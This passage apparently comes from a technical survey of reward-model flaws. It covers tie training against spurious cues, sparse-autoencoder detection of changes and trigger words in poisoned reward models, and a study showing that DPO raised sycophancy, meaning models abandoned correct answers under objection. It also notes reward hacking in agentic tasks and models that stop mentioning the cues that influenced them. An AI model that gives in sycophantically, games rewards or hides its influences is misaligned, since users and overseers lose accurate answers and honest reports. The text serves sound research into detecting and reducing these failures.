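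So the claim holds in the linear model, but the effect is modest. Cutting every cue to a tenth of its weight would take a dataset in which 90% of the pairs were ties. Edited ties can exaggerate a known cue and so reduce its weight faster, but they can also increase reliance on another cue, as happened in UrbanCars. In the earlier example with two correlated cues, making 25% of the data ties that differed only in length raised the weight on headings from 0.056 to 0.077. The same number of natural ties would have lowered both weights to 0.042. A developer could therefore use edited ties for known cues and natural ties for the rest.

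The hotel test with low-contrast ties comes closest to testing this. Those ties raised accuracy with reversed cues from 64% to 77%, so ties can evidently help even if nobody maximises the contrast in a cue.

But Moya and colleagues planted all the cues, and the cues rose and fell together, so the test could not show whether ties that differ in some cues reduce reliance on others. A follow-up test could keep lobby size the same within every tie and measure how much the model still relied on it. Another could have people who don't know the planted cues choose the ties.

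In their follow-up, Moya and colleagues say that how to construct useful ties for an unknown cue is an open question. They point out that borrowing answers from other prompts, as RRM does, doesn't require knowing the cue. However, two answers written for different prompts also differ in content, so the theory of tie training doesn't cover them.

Correct judgements of equality are also harder to obtain for an unnamed cue, because annotators don't know to guard against it.

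It is also hard to check whether an unnamed cue has lost its influence, because accuracy can improve without the model becoming less sensitive to the cue. This happened when Moya and colleagues trained a finished model further on hotel ties. In the emoji task, the same procedure raised accuracy with unrelated emojis from 71.1% to 81.7%, but it also raised the average squared margin between responses that differed only in emojis from 20.7 to 24.7. The researchers could measure this by deleting the emojis, which a developer would do only after suspecting that emojis mattered.

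Ties might help people suspect cues they hadn't noticed. If careful judges call two responses equal but a reward model gives them very different scores, either the judges missed something or the model is relying on a cue. Someone could read the ties with the largest score gaps and look for features that the higher-scoring responses share.

### Searching a reward model's internal features

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examines the activations inside reward models for signs of unreliable cues. Its main tool is a sparse autoencoder, a network that turns a model's activations $h$ into a much longer list of features $z$, only a few of which are active at once:

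$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises $\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$, so the features have to reconstruct the activations while staying mostly at zero. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept, and a cue that was mixed with other information in the activations gets its own features.

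The researchers made three kinds of change that should not affect which response is better. They had GPT-4o paraphrase the words that most affected the score. They added a warning to the better response and a reassuring sentence to the worse one. For a reward model trained on deliberately poisoned data, they added a trigger word to the prompt. They used pairs that a reward model ranked correctly before the change and incorrectly after it.

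A classifier then tried to tell the changed pairs from the originals. For the repair, a small extra layer learned a correction to the reward from the sparse features:

$$R_{\text{corr}}(x,y) = R(x,y) + w^\top \mathrm{LayerNorm}(z) + b$$

LayerNorm puts the features on a common scale. The table gives results for a dataset about harmless answers. In the detection columns, guessing would be right about half the time. In the last column, accuracy was zero before the repair because of how the researchers selected the pairs.

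| Reward model | Change | Detection from raw activations | Detection from sparse features | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Paraphrase | 50.9% | 94.6% | 20.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Added sentences | 68.9% | 93.9% | 81.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-4B | Paraphrase | 56.1% | 94.9% | 33.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-4B | Added sentences | 77.5% | 94.9% | 95.2% |
| Beaver-7B | Paraphrase | 54.1% | 92.1% | 65.3% |
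| Beaver-7B | Added sentences | 78.8% | 95.5% | 100.0% |
| Poisoned-Reward-7B | Paraphrase | 51.4% | 92.7% | 26.6% |
| Poisoned-Reward-7B | Added sentences | 73.6% | 98.2% | 92.0% |
| Poisoned-Reward-7B | Trigger word | 54.3% | 92.7% | 21.3% |

Sparse features made every change much easier to detect, but detectable changes were not always repairable. The learned correction worked well for the added sentences and poorly for most paraphrases, probably because a paraphrase alters many small features at once. Another method, which suppresses the features that a change activates most, restored 95.1% of the pairs with the trigger word. After the learned correction, the models still ranked between 85% and 98% of the unchanged pairs correctly.

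These methods do not discover unknown cues by themselves. The researchers chose each kind of change in advance, such as an added sentence, and trained a separate detector on examples of it. They report that the advantage of sparse features also holds for unseen variants, but those variants are still of the kinds they chose. The paraphrase detectors may also have learned to recognise GPT-4o's wording rather than the features that had misled the reward model.

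The sparse features could still help people name a cue. When the researchers traced the unstable features back to individual words, they found the added sentences and the trigger word. For paraphrases, the words they found were more scattered.

### Behaviour that the comparisons do not show

Even a fix for a known problem may fail in a new setting. In Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking, models trained on chat-style feedback still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where a model carries out a series of actions. Consistency training can also make such failures harder to find, because it made models less likely to mention the cues that influenced them.

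Preference training can create a problem in a setting that its comparisons hardly cover. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models abandoned a correct answer under pressure. They asked 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions that every model in the study had answered correctly, and followed each answer with an objection, such as a claim that a textbook disagreed. They averaged the results over 11 different objections.

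OLMo-3-7B, whose training data is public, gave in 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. Yet only 4% of the DPO comparisons had more than one turn of conversation. A search found just 11 comparisons in which the user corrected a fact, and none showed a model wrongly giving in.

The comparisons did not reward agreement in general either. A language model labelled 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones as endorsing the user's position. When exactly one of two responses endorsed a false premise, it was chosen only 10.6% of the time. The mechanism Shapira and colleagues described, in which annotators reward agreement, therefore does not explain this result.

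Blank and colleagues trace the effect to the models that wrote the responses. In about half of the data, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. Suppose that $p_C(y)$ and $p_R(y)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to a response. If one of two responses comes from each model, the probability that the first is the chosen one is

$$\frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2) + p_C(y_2)\,p_R(y_1)} = \sigma\left(\log\frac{p_C(y_1)}{p_R(y_1)} - \log\frac{p_C(y_2)}{p_R(y_2)}\right)$$

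This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a score of $\log\big(p_C(y)/p_R(y)\big)$, so the reward that best predicts the labels favours whatever the larger model is more likely to write than the smaller one. Qwen3-32B gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. A student model that learns to resemble Qwen3-32B and differ from Qwen3-0.6B could therefore learn to give in to objections without seeing an example of it.

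To test the explanation, the researchers trained 15 student models on responses from different pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' rates of giving in accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Larger teachers were often more sycophantic, so the correlation can't fully separate the effect of this ratio from that of the difference in size. When trained on the comparisons between the two Qwen models, the student gave in 35% of the time with the original labels and 0.6% of the time with the labels reversed.

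To find the pairs that might be causing the sycophancy, the researchers scored each one by how closely the difference between its responses, measured in the model's activations, matched the change that DPO had caused on the test questions. Removing the 60,000 highest-scoring pairs did not reduce sycophancy. Training on 75,000 random pairs produced the full increase, so the signal was spread across the data. Six other preference-training methods raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO, while supervised training on the chosen responses alone produced less than half the increase.

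Changing how the data was produced worked better. Training only on the other half of the OLMo data, in which GPT-4.1 picked the winning and losing responses from those written by 23 models, caused less than half of the increase in sycophancy. Tülu-3-8B's official comparisons also came from a pool of models, and its sycophancy fell slightly during DPO. When Blank and colleagues replaced those responses with ones from the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled. Nobody has to suspect sycophancy beforehand to mix the sources, but mixing may not help if the models that write the better responses are all sycophantic.

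Another possible remedy is to use ties, pairing equally good answers from the large and small models and labeling the winners at random. This would make authorship less predictive of the label, but Blank and colleagues did not test it. The small model may rarely match the large one on hard prompts, in which case most ties would come from easy prompts.
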